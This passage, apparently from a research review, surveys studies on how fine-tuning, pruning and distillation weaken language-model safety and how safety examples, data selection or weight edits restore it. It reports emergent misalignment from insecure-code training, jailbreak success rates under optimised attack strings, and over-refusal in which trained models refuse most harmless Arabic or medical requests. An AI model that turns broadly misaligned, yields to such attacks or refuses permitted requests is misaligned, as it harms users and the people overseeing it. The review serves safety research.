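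The damage mostly stayed within each pair. After training on research data, for example, the models gave misaligned answers to only 2.0–5.3% of the gender-equality questions. The largest exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose rate on privacy questions rose to 13.0% after the physical-safety training.

The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, so they also checked whether shared wording explained the effect. The rates fell when they reworded the privacy questions, but stayed well above those of the original models.

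### Fifty matched examples against 4,000 general ones

Bakman and colleagues first tried the usual remedy of mixing general safety data into the fine-tuning set. They added between 500 and 4,000 examples with answers labelled safe from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a public dataset with labels for 19 kinds of harm. In a separate test, they added Bianchi and colleagues' 2,483 safety examples. Neither source reliably reduced privacy misalignment, which remained high even when safety examples outnumbered task examples by four to one. Larger additions did not steadily lower it. General data helped modestly in a few other cases, such as the Qwen models on gender equality.

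The researchers then tried examples from the affected domain. They split the test questions at random, had GPT-5.6 Sol write sound answers to one part, and mixed 10 to 250 of these into the 1,000 training examples. On the remaining questions, 50 examples restored the original rate of misaligned answers for privacy, and 25 did so for gender equality. For physical safety, the Qwen models needed 50 and the Llama models 10. The Llama models needed fewer partly because fine-tuning had raised their rates by only about six points. Even at the original rate, more than a fifth of their answers were misaligned.

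The figure of 50 may be too optimistic for real use. The matched examples and the remaining test questions came from the same generated set, so they share a style as well as a subject. Real users would ask about privacy in more varied ways.

The two datasets also differ in more than subject. The matched examples are ordinary requests for advice, written in the same form as the test questions, while the general data consists largely of responses to risky requests. The experiment has no control set of good advice on unrelated subjects, written in the same form as the privacy questions. It therefore shows that the 50 matched examples worked better than the 4,000 general ones, but not that subject alone made the difference.

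A developer also has to know which domain needs the examples. Someone who fine-tunes a model on advice about research data may not think to test it on smart-home recordings. Existing datasets can cause the same problem. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 questions from the Dolly dataset that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these made the models worse at questions about which group of job applicants to avoid. Training on 391 random Dolly examples did less damage.

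Putting between 2 and 32 good privacy examples in the prompt before each question also nearly eliminated the misalignment, without any change to the weights. The same method worked in the other two domains, except for Llama 3 8B on gender equality. A general instruction to distinguish between contexts was much less effective. It lowered privacy misalignment by at most six points and sometimes made the other two domains worse.

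### Why similar questions change together

Bakman and colleagues base their explanation on how the original model represents the questions. They compared its activations at the last token of each question and found that privacy questions were almost as close to the research questions as the research questions were to each other. Ordinary Dolly questions and XSTest prompts were further away.

A simple linear layer shows why this matters. For an input h and a weight matrix W, the output is hW. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, the output moves by hΔW. The movements for a research question and a privacy question therefore differ by

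$$h_{\text{research}}\,\Delta W - h_{\text{privacy}}\,\Delta W = (h_{\text{research}} - h_{\text{privacy}})\,\Delta W$$

When the two inputs are nearly the same, this difference is small unless ΔW strongly amplifies the features that distinguish them. Training on research questions alone does not push ΔW toward amplifying those features.

The same reasoning may explain why matched examples help, although the researchers did not test this. With both kinds of question in the training data, the loss stays high until the model learns to answer them differently. General safety examples are probably further from these questions, so the model can learn to answer the general examples correctly without separating research data from private data.

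The researchers did test the other parts of their account:

- They averaged the movement of the research questions during fine-tuning and added it to the original model's activations on privacy questions. This produced far more misaligned answers than adding a random vector.
- Privacy questions had moved in much the same direction as research questions, while the control questions had moved less similarly.
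- During a new round of fine-tuning, they subtracted the average activation of the test questions from the activations of the training questions. This made the two groups less alike, and misalignment fell substantially in most cases.

The last experiment is the best evidence that similarity helps cause the problem, but it also slowed learning slightly. Averaged over the models, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on the training answers from 3.99 to 0.94, while the altered version lowered it to 1.32. This was still almost nine-tenths of the usual improvement, so weaker learning is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

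### Repairing broad damage with data from elsewhere

Experiments on emergent misalignment, where narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, seem to suggest the opposite. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts, each with a harmful answer and a sound one.

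The researchers damaged a model by training it on harmful answers from one cell, then trained it on sound answers from one cell to repair it. They repeated this for all 144 combinations of damage and repair cells on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and OLMo 3 7B. They then counted the coherent but clearly misaligned answers to 240 separate prompts covering 29 subjects. Most repairs brought the rate of these answers close to zero, whichever cell had caused the damage. For example, sound financial summaries could repair a model damaged by bad medical advice.

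This is good evidence that a repair for broad damage does not need to match the source of the damage. It provides little evidence of how much data the repair needs, because every repair used the full 4,100 examples, as many as had caused the damage. The 240 prompts also measure misbehaviour across many subjects, so a model could do well on them and still give bad answers in the cell where it was damaged.

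Askin and colleagues partly filled that gap in a further experiment, training damaged models to imitate the original model on the same 240 broad prompts, with five answers to each. They then tested each repaired model on medical advice, medical critiques, financial advice and financial critiques, one of which had been the source of its damage. Average misalignment fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3 14B. No repaired model averaged more than 1.0% across the four categories, so none can have had a rate much above 4% in the category that had damaged it.

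In that experiment, broad data also repaired the local damage, but the broad prompts included related subjects (health, finance and sport) and covered all four tasks. The student also learned from the original model's probabilities for every next token, which carry more information than written answers. When the researchers replaced the broad data with 800 of the harmful examples that had caused the damage, training on the original model's probabilities still reduced average misalignment to 3.3% in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen.

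In the grid, misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain. A small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences showed the same pattern. After it was taught wrong answers for one task in one domain, it gave wrong answers 84–93% of the time on that task in all five domains, while its performance on some other tasks hardly changed. So after training a model on medical advice, developers may need to check its financial advice more urgently than its medical summaries.

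### Secure code or health advice?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared matched and unrelated repair data more directly and with far fewer examples. They first damaged GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, much as Betley and colleagues had. They then trained it on either secure code, which matches the domain of the damage, or correct health advice, which does not.

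After 35 updates, misaligned answers on 44 open-ended questions had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. Wang and colleagues report using 120 examples, although 35 batches of four would be 140. In their summary table, they report that 200 benign examples suppressed the misalignment completely. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 examples sharply reduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model, though the researchers could misalign it again afterwards.

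The difference between 0.1% and 0.5% is too small to matter much, but the two repaired models behaved differently. By the end of the longer repair runs, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated data mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading, while matched data also reverses what the model originally learned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels after 180 updates, so the 44 questions make the repair look more complete than it was.

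The paper's account of how the damage spreads helps explain this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into components that people can often interpret. One component responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. If insecure code does its broad damage by strengthening this component, any data in which the assistant behaves well could weaken it, including health advice that teaches the model nothing about secure code. The component did become less active during the health training, but it did not return to its original level.

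### When similarity weakens safety

Matching safety data to the task does not always help. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to keep less of their safety behaviour after fine-tuning when the data that first taught them to refuse was more similar to the fine-tuning data.

The researchers trained their own chat models from a base Llama 2 7B, using 52,000 general conversations plus safe answers to up to 7,774 harmful prompts. They selected subsets of the safety examples by measuring each one's cosine similarity to the later fine-tuning examples, based on a chat model's internal activations at the last token of each answer. Each subset contained the most similar examples, the least similar or a random selection. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning to each resulting model, using either Alpaca or dialogue summaries.

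| Safety data in the original training | Harmful answers after Alpaca | Harmful answers after dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 29.7% |

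For each task and size, the least similar data gave the safest model. Its advantage over the most similar data was three to seven points here, and reached about ten points on harmless tasks in some of the other tests. But when the researchers fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples instead, the model with the 5,000 least similar safety examples gave harmful answers slightly more often than the model with the 5,000 most similar (69.7% against 67.0%). In Llama 2 13B, part of the gap existed before fine-tuning, when models with the 5,000 most similar safety examples gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time on average, against 10.3% for those with the least similar.

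Volume mattered at least as much as similarity. Increasing the least similar data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples cut harmful answers by about six points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and by 12 after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. Using all the data cut them further, even though this included the most similar examples.

These results need not contradict the evidence that safety examples in the task's format protect a model, because the studies introduced the safety data at different times. Hsiung and colleagues trained the model on safety data first, so the task data could then overwrite what it had learned. Eiras and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues, mixed matching safety examples into the task data, so the model had to keep refusing while it learned the task. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety data similar to the task data produces refusal behaviour too narrow to survive further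 training. Bakman and colleagues' account suggests that if task questions resemble the harmful requests in the safety data, training on the task may change the model's responses to both. No study has yet tested either explanation directly.

### Does the breadth of the damage explain the difference?

One way to reconcile these studies is that general data can repair a broad loss of safety behaviour, while a narrow loss needs data from the matching domain. A model with emergent misalignment has learned a tendency that is wrong in nearly every context, so training on good answers about almost any subject helps correct it. A model with context confusion has learned something that is right in one context and wrong in another, and general safety examples do not teach it to tell the two apart.

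Measurements of the models' activations give this some support. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that emergent misalignment from different datasets produced similar directions in a model's activations, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Bakman and colleagues, however, found that the corresponding directions for their three domains were nearly perpendicular, so a repair that weakened one would have little effect on the others.

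Broadly misaligned models do not always share a single misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a test on two copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. The medical model misbehaved less when its own misalignment direction was removed, but more when the code model's direction was removed instead. Data that repairs one broadly misaligned model may therefore not work as well on another.

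The results in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) fit the proposed explanation better. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, and added between 1% and 50% ordinary helpful answers. Randomly chosen helpful answers reduced broad misalignment somewhat, but the models still learned the narrow misbehaviour.

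Choosing the examples more carefully did better. For each one, Kaczér and colleagues compared the loss of deliberately misaligned models with that of an aligned model:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the score. If the misaligned models have an average loss of 1.5 on an answer and the aligned model has 1.0, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals. The researchers removed these because they made the models' answers to general questions less coherent. The remaining examples prevented broad misalignment most effectively overall. The models still learned the narrow misbehaviour, as might be expected, since the harmful examples stayed in the training data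 throughout and nothing in the general data contradicted them.

The following table compares how data from outside the damaged domain worked in each study.

| Study | Data from outside the damaged domain | Broad misalignment | Misbehaviour in the damaged domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakman and colleagues | 500–4,000 general safety examples, mixed in | Little to begin with | No reliable improvement |
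| Kaczér and colleagues | Helpful answers, 1–50%, mixed in | Reduced | Remained |
| Wang and colleagues | About 120 health answers, afterwards | Fell to 0.5% | More than after secure-code training |
| Askin and colleagues, one cell | 4,100 sound answers, afterwards | Mostly near zero | Not tested separately |
| Askin and colleagues, original model as teacher | 240 prompts on 29 subjects, afterwards | Not tested separately | Near zero |

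The first three rows fit the explanation, but the last row shows that it is too simple, because broad data also repaired the damaged domain. Coverage may be a better explanation. General data works if it includes questions close enough to the damaged ones, or if the damage comes from a tendency that appears across many subjects. Askin and colleagues' broad prompts met both conditions, while Bakman and colleagues' general safety data probably met neither.

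Loss of refusal mostly seems to extend across domains. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* reports that the original model's refusal direction works across its different fine-tuned versions, without safety data from their domains. But refusal can also fail on narrow types of request, such as the maths-style requests that Lyu and colleagues' model still failed to refuse after training with safety data. A general test can easily miss misbehaviour that survives only in contexts resembling the training data.

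Timing could also explain why the results differ. Bakman and colleagues mixed the safety data into the training that caused the damage, whereas Wang and colleagues and Askin and colleagues repaired the model afterwards. General data might work better against context confusion if it were used after the damaging training.

Another possibility is that matched examples work because they are the ones the model gets wrong, as in Zhang and colleagues' DataRx experiments. If so, 4,000 general examples add little because the model already handles most of them. The DataRx score would probably have missed the useful examples in Bakman and colleagues' experiments, though, because it measures the model before fine-tuning, when their models still answered nearly all the privacy questions well. A developer would have to run a trial fine-tuning first and then look for the questions the model answered worse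 than before.

### Crossing domain match with volume

No study here varies both the domain and the amount of repair data while keeping everything else fixed. An experiment could do this with two damaged versions of the same chat model, one trained on Bakman and colleagues' research-data answers and the other on insecure code. Each version would receive five kinds of repair data in separate runs:

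- examples that match the damaged domain in both subject and question form
- examples on the same subject in a different form
- good answers on unrelated subjects
- refusals of general harmful requests
- examples chosen from a large mixed pool because the damaged model answers them badly

The researchers would use 10, 50, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 examples of each kind, and would repeat the smaller sets so that every run had the same number of updates from repair data. Otherwise, a larger set would also mean more training. To separate the effect of timing, they would test every setup both with the data mixed into fine-tuning and with it added afterwards. That makes 100 combinations, or 300 runs with three repetitions of each.

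The test questions should come from a different source than the repair data, which would correct the main weakness of the 50-example result. They should cover the damaged domain, many other subjects and harmless requests that sound risky. The researchers should also check that the first model still recommends sharing research data, since a repair that removed this advice would undo the fine-tuning instead of correcting its side effect.

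If breadth explains the conflict, a small number of unrelated good answers should repair the code model's broad misbehaviour, but even 4,000 should not fix the privacy failures. If timing explains it, general data should repair both models when it comes last. The mixed pool matters most in practice because a developer can use it without knowing which domain has gone wrong. If 50 examples from that pool worked as well as 50 matched ones, finding the model's current mistakes would matter more than guessing the right subject in advance.

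## What happens in medicine and in languages other than English?

When developers adapt a model for patients, "in-domain" data usually means data on medical topics, where the standard for a safe answer is also different. Someone with chest pain needs cautious advice and a referral, and a plain refusal could do harm. For a model adapted for Arabic speakers, "in-domain" refers to the language, which people write in several forms.

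### Do medical models lose safety behaviour?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in Japanese on 2,345 conversations in *JMedEthicBench*. In each, the user works towards a harmful request over three turns, often starting with an innocent question. The requests violate guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, and two judge models score every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

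Two of the medical models, II-Medical 8B and 32B, can be compared directly with the Qwen3 models of the same size that their developer fine-tuned to make them. The average score fell from 5.60 for Qwen3 8B to 4.50 for its medical version, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32B pair. The larger medical model therefore scored below Qwen3 8B, although larger models were generally safer on this test.

Liu and colleagues also ran six medical models on an English version of the test. The share of conversations in which every answer scored above 2 was 14–36% in Japanese and 8–16% in English, and all six models had a lower share in English. The Japanese language is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores. The English test did not include the general models, so it does not show how much medical training reduces safety in English.

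A wider comparison found no consistent loss of safety in medical models. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 14 medical models and their general counterparts 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The medical models' rate of medical ethics violations was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but the difference was not significant, and only seven of the 14 were safer than their counterparts.

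Whether medical models were safer than their general counterparts depended on who had trained them. The UltraMedical models were safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. The test may understate the damage to safety, because many of the general models were already unsafe. Llama models, for example, violated medical ethics in 80.7% of cases on average.

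Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made the 4B MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

### Choosing medical answers that are safe for patients

Fine-tuning on medical data can weaken a model's safety partly because the training answers are themselves risky. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 patient questions with doctors' replies from an online consultation site. A judge model rated only 27.7% of the replies as safe. In one example, a patient with pain and a swollen neck after a root canal asks whether to fly and go diving the next day. The doctor sees no need to postpone the trip and prescribes an antibiotic, with doses.

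Under the judge's criteria, individual prescriptions are also unsafe because a chatbot is not a licensed doctor. Some replies may therefore have been reasonable from a doctor but not from a model, which is similar to the context confusion that Bakman and colleagues studied.

Shi and colleagues' method, S-BDS, uses a trusted set to select safer training answers from a pool. To build the trusted set, they had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 25,000 replies and five clinicians review them. The pool holds another 25,000 examples, of which 20,000 are rewritten replies that no clinician reviewed and 5,000 are original replies rated as high-risk.

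Like the search for a single safety example in Zhang and colleagues' one-shot repair, the selection is a two-level problem:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^{*}(\omega);\, z^{i}_{\text{safe}}\big), \qquad \theta^{*}(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\, z^{j})$$

The lower level, on the right, trains the model on the N examples in the pool, giving example j a weight σⱼ. The upper level adjusts the parameters ω, which set these weights, so that the trained model has a low loss ℓ on the M reviewed examples.

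Solving this exactly would require a new training run for every choice of weights. The researchers therefore train one model on both sets and update the weights as they go, using the combined objective

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\ \frac{1-\gamma}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(\theta;\, z^{i}_{\text{safe}})+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\, z^{j})+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma_j(\omega)}{N}\log\frac{\sigma_j(\omega)}{N}$$

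where γ sets the balance between the two sets. An example whose loss stays high tends to lose weight. Because the model is also learning the reviewed answers, replies that conflict with them should be among the hardest to fit. The last term, with strength λ, keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples, which would leave the rest without a meaningful ranking.

Two further parameters control the final training mix. The selection ratio p is the share of the pool that the researchers keep, here 0.8. They combine those 20,000 examples with the 25,000 reviewed ones to make a safety set S. The safety weight ρ then balances S against a task set T of 50,000 unscreened examples:

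$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; S)+(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; T)$$

The next table shows results for the selection alone, with models trained only on examples from the pool. The safe rate is the share of answers GPT-4 judged safe across 466 risky patient questions, and the health score measures the quality of answers in medical conversations. SEAL is an earlier two-level method without the last term.

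| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B: safe rate | Llama 3.1 8B: health score | Qwen3 8B: safe rate | Qwen3 8B: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3% | 15.1% | 79.8% | 30.8% |
| Random 80% | 62.9% | 14.6% | 81.8% | 31.2% |
| SEAL, 80% | 64.7% | 18.9% | 82.6% | 31.3% |
| S-BDS, 80% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 85.6% | 31.8% |

S-BDS had the highest safe rate on both models, but part of its lead may be noise. Dropping a random fifth of the pool raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, even though it should leave the share of risky replies about the same. S-BDS leads SEAL by 4.6 points, or about 22 answers, and the researchers used a single random seed. The setup also suits the method, because the researchers discarded exactly the fifth of the pool that they knew to be the high-risk share, which a developer with real data would not know.

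The safety weight had a larger effect:

| Safety weight ρ | Llama 3.1 8B: safe rate | Llama 3.1 8B: health score | Qwen3 8B: safe rate | Qwen3 8B: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task data only) | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| 0.25 | 42.7% | 20.5% | 71.9% | 33.9% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| 0.75 | 64.2% | 20.1% | 82.6% | 33.2% |
| 1 (safety data only) | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

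Training on the safety set alone nearly doubled Llama's safe rate compared with training on task data alone, and the health score hardly changed. The health score probably held steady because the safety examples are complete medical answers, so the model learns medicine from them as well as caution. An equal mix of safety and task data produced the best health scores.

These are good results for carefully revised medical data, but they show little about small safety sets. S contains 45,000 examples, and clinicians checked more than half of them in three rounds. The comparison also leaves out the original models and a run on the reviewed examples alone, so it is unclear how much of the original safety survived or how much the selected examples added to the reviewed ones.

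### Restoring refusal without medical data

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, by contrast, uses no safety data from the domain. Its method, SPECTRA, starts by averaging the original model's activations over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, all from general datasets. The difference between the two averages at each layer and token position is a candidate refusal direction, and SPECTRA uses 32 more prompts of each kind to choose the best candidate.

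They then run another general set of harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model to find the main directions of a layer's output. If Π projects onto those directions and r is the refusal direction, the new weight matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top}\, \Pi W$$

For an input that used to produce the output h, the layer now produces

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r$$

The edit strengthens an existing refusal signal by an amount that depends on α. Harmless prompts should produce little of that signal, so the edit should barely affect them.

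The researchers credit much of this selectivity to the restriction to a small subspace, but in the Llama models Π kept more than half of the directions (2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096), so much of the output for harmless prompts could pass through it too. The selectivity may come mainly from r, which they built to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

SPECTRA was tested on five published models that outside developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the edit. The attack in the third column adds an optimised string of characters to each request.

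| Model | General requests | General requests with attack | Requests in the model's domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.0% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Before the edit, four of the five models refused nearly all plain harmful requests on general topics but answered 8–29% of those in their own domain, so a general test would have made them look safe. General prompts were still enough to improve domain safety in four models. On Llama 2 for finance, the improvement was about two of 142 requests. Two-thirds of the attacks that had worked on the law model still worked after the edit.

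SPECTRA needs the original model's weights and separate settings for each fine-tuned model. The published search over α used the same kind of attack as the third column, so those results may be somewhat optimistic. The paper also doesn't report the original models' ASR on domain requests, so it is unclear whether the edit restored lost refusals or added new ones.

The evidence on over-refusal is incomplete for medicine. SPECTRA changed the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while other direct edits and steering methods raised it much more. But the test doesn't cover harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of an opioid, and models edited with SPECTRA could refuse more of those.

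### Arabic: refusing harmful and harmless prompts

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured refusal on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. They started from five chat models that no one had deliberately damaged, so their study is about adding refusal in Arabic rather than recovering it.

When trained on refusals alone, three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten updates, and the other two did so within 30. At 32 examples per update, ten updates use only 320 refusals. Zhang and colleagues' one-shot repair makes about as many updates on a single refusal. The training settings differ, but the Arabic result makes it more important to test that repair for over-refusal.

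Mixing in helpful answers made the models more selective about what they refused. The harmful prompts in the training data came from a translation of BeaverTails into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. For each model, Zbib and colleagues looked for the mix that produced the fewest refusals of harmless prompts while the model still refused at least 90% of harmful ones. They chose 5% refusals for four models and 20% for Fanar.

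| Model | Harmful prompts refused: before | Harmful prompts refused: after | Harmless prompts refused: before | Harmless prompts refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% | 92.3% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7% | 90.0% | 28.8% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1% | 92.8% | 9.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 92.4% | 8.3% | 18.6% |

ALLaM and Fanar, the two models built mainly for Arabic, improved on both measures. The three multilingual models refused more harmful prompts but also at least twice as many harmless ones. The true trade-off may be worse, because the automatic judge overstated the models' performance. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge counted 82.0% of harmful prompts and 16.7% of harmless ones as refused, compared with 76.7% and 23.3% under the human labels.

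The training transferred only partly to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal of harmful Arabizi prompts rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, and Fanar's rose from 43.8% to 53.3%. Llama 3 reached the highest rate, 88.6%, but also refused 57.1% of harmless prompts. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o mini generated the Arabizi prompts and the judge was less accurate on them. Even so, testing only formal Arabic would miss most of the problem.

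### When a teacher's safe answers make students less safe

Training data in the right language also needs good answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers gave about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, then used LoRA to train three student models to imitate its answers. On a separate test in ten languages, the teacher had an attack success rate of 3.1%, lower than that of any student.

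The student models did not learn the teacher model's safety behaviour. The researchers suspected that the teacher's more nuanced answers were the cause, so they repeated the training with only its simple refusals.

| Student | ASR: original | ASR: all answers | ASR: simple refusals | Maths: original | Maths: all answers | Maths: simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
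| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

ASR rose in all three models, but over repeated runs the rise was significant only in Gemma and Qwen. Larger models from the same three families also became less safe, so the models' small size does not explain the result.

The researchers offer three explanations and put most weight on catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier abilities. The lower maths scores suggest some forgetting, but they don't explain the loss of safety. With simple refusals, maths scores stayed well below their original levels while Llama and Qwen became safer than before. With the full set of answers, Gemma and Llama lost about the same amount of maths ability, yet only Gemma's safety collapsed.

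The best-supported explanation is that the distilled model learns the wrong behaviour from the teacher's nuanced answers. When a user asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, the teacher, o1-mini, discussed supposed benefits such as motorways and said they could not be separated from the regime's crimes. The distilled Gemma listed ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time. A judge model classed 33.1% of the teacher's answers as close to harmful content in this way and 57.2% as simple refusals.

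However, the simple-refusal run also left out the remaining 9.7%, which includes irrelevant answers and any that complied with the request. The improvement may come partly from removing these plainly bad examples. The researchers did not test the students on harmless prompts that sound risky, and the Arabic results show how easily refusal-only training can cause over-refusal. The students still solved most of the maths problems, so they had not learned to refuse everything.

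The last explanation is that distillation amplified the teacher's weaknesses. No experiment isolates this effect. If some of the teacher's answers were harmful, imitating them without amplification could also account for part of the damage.

### Is domain safety data better than general safety data?

None of these studies compares the two directly. The closest test is Bakman and colleagues' comparison of matched and general examples, but the two sets of examples differed in form as well as subject.

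SPECTRA's results suggest that general prompts can restore much of the refusal that a medical or legal model lacks, but the researchers did not compute the refusal direction from medical or legal prompts. S-BDS supports using medical safety data when the goal is cautious advice, which general refusals don't teach. Shi and colleagues did not train a model on general safety data, though, so the advantage of medical data over general data is an inference. The weak transfer to Arabizi suggests that the written form matters, but no model was trained on Arabizi refusals.

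The language question would be the easiest to settle. Zbib and colleagues translated their harmful prompts from an English dataset, so they could train one copy of each model on the English originals and another on the Arabic translations, using the same refusals in each language. Testing both copies on harmful and harmless Arabic prompts would show what training on the Arabic wording adds.

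## Does refusal return after pruning or distillation?

A few safety examples can restore refusal after fine-tuning, probably because the model still encodes which requests are harmful. Pruning deletes weights, so it could delete that knowledge too. A distilled student model keeps all its weights but may copy its teacher's faults. Researchers have studied repair after compression much less than repair after fine-tuning, and some of the main results come from very small models or from models that also process images.

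### Removing whole layers

Dhoka and colleagues pruned and healed four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B lost two of their 16 layers, SmolLM2 1.7B lost four of 24, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost seven of 28. They chose cuts that did serious damage but left some ability to measure. When they removed four layers from Llama, five of the six abilities they tested fell to chance level.

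The healing data came from six pools of up to 1,000 examples each: structured output, function calling, instruction following, maths, safety and general instructions. The safety pool mixed harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with harmless Alpaca instructions. The unpruned version of each model wrote the answers for all six pools. A uniform heal on 1 million tokens draws equally on the pools, so about 167,000 tokens come from the safety pool.

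The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% afterwards. The table shows retention, which is the score after pruning or healing divided by the original score. The safety score is the balanced one described earlier, which also penalises over-refusal.

| Model | Safety: pruned | Safety: 1M tokens | Safety: 4.48M tokens | Maths: pruned | Maths: 1M tokens | Maths: 4.48M tokens |
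|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

After training on 1 million tokens, every model's safety score was within 4% of the original, and further training changed it little. Maths scores kept improving with more training, but even the best model had regained less than 60% of its original score after 4.48 million tokens. This may be because a refusal needs only a short, familiar opening, while a maths answer needs several correct steps in a row.

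The longer healing run repeats the same examples, so it shows the effect of more training rather than a larger dataset. In three of the four models, training only the last three layers gave clearly lower average retention than training all layers with LoRA on the same data for the same number of tokens.

The researchers detected refusals by searching the start of each response for 27 stock phrases. This method matched a human label on 92% of 240 responses, but it doesn't distinguish harmful answers from garbled ones. The fall in refusals after pruning may therefore overstate the rise in usable harmful answers.

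### Two kinds of behaviour, one score

Retention makes pruning look milder than it is, because the safety score starts from a chance level of 0.50. The pruned Qwen model kept 0.80 of its original score of 0.73, which is about 0.58, but only just over a third of the part above 0.50:

$$\frac{0.80\times 0.73-0.50}{0.73-0.50}=\frac{0.084}{0.23}\approx 0.37$$

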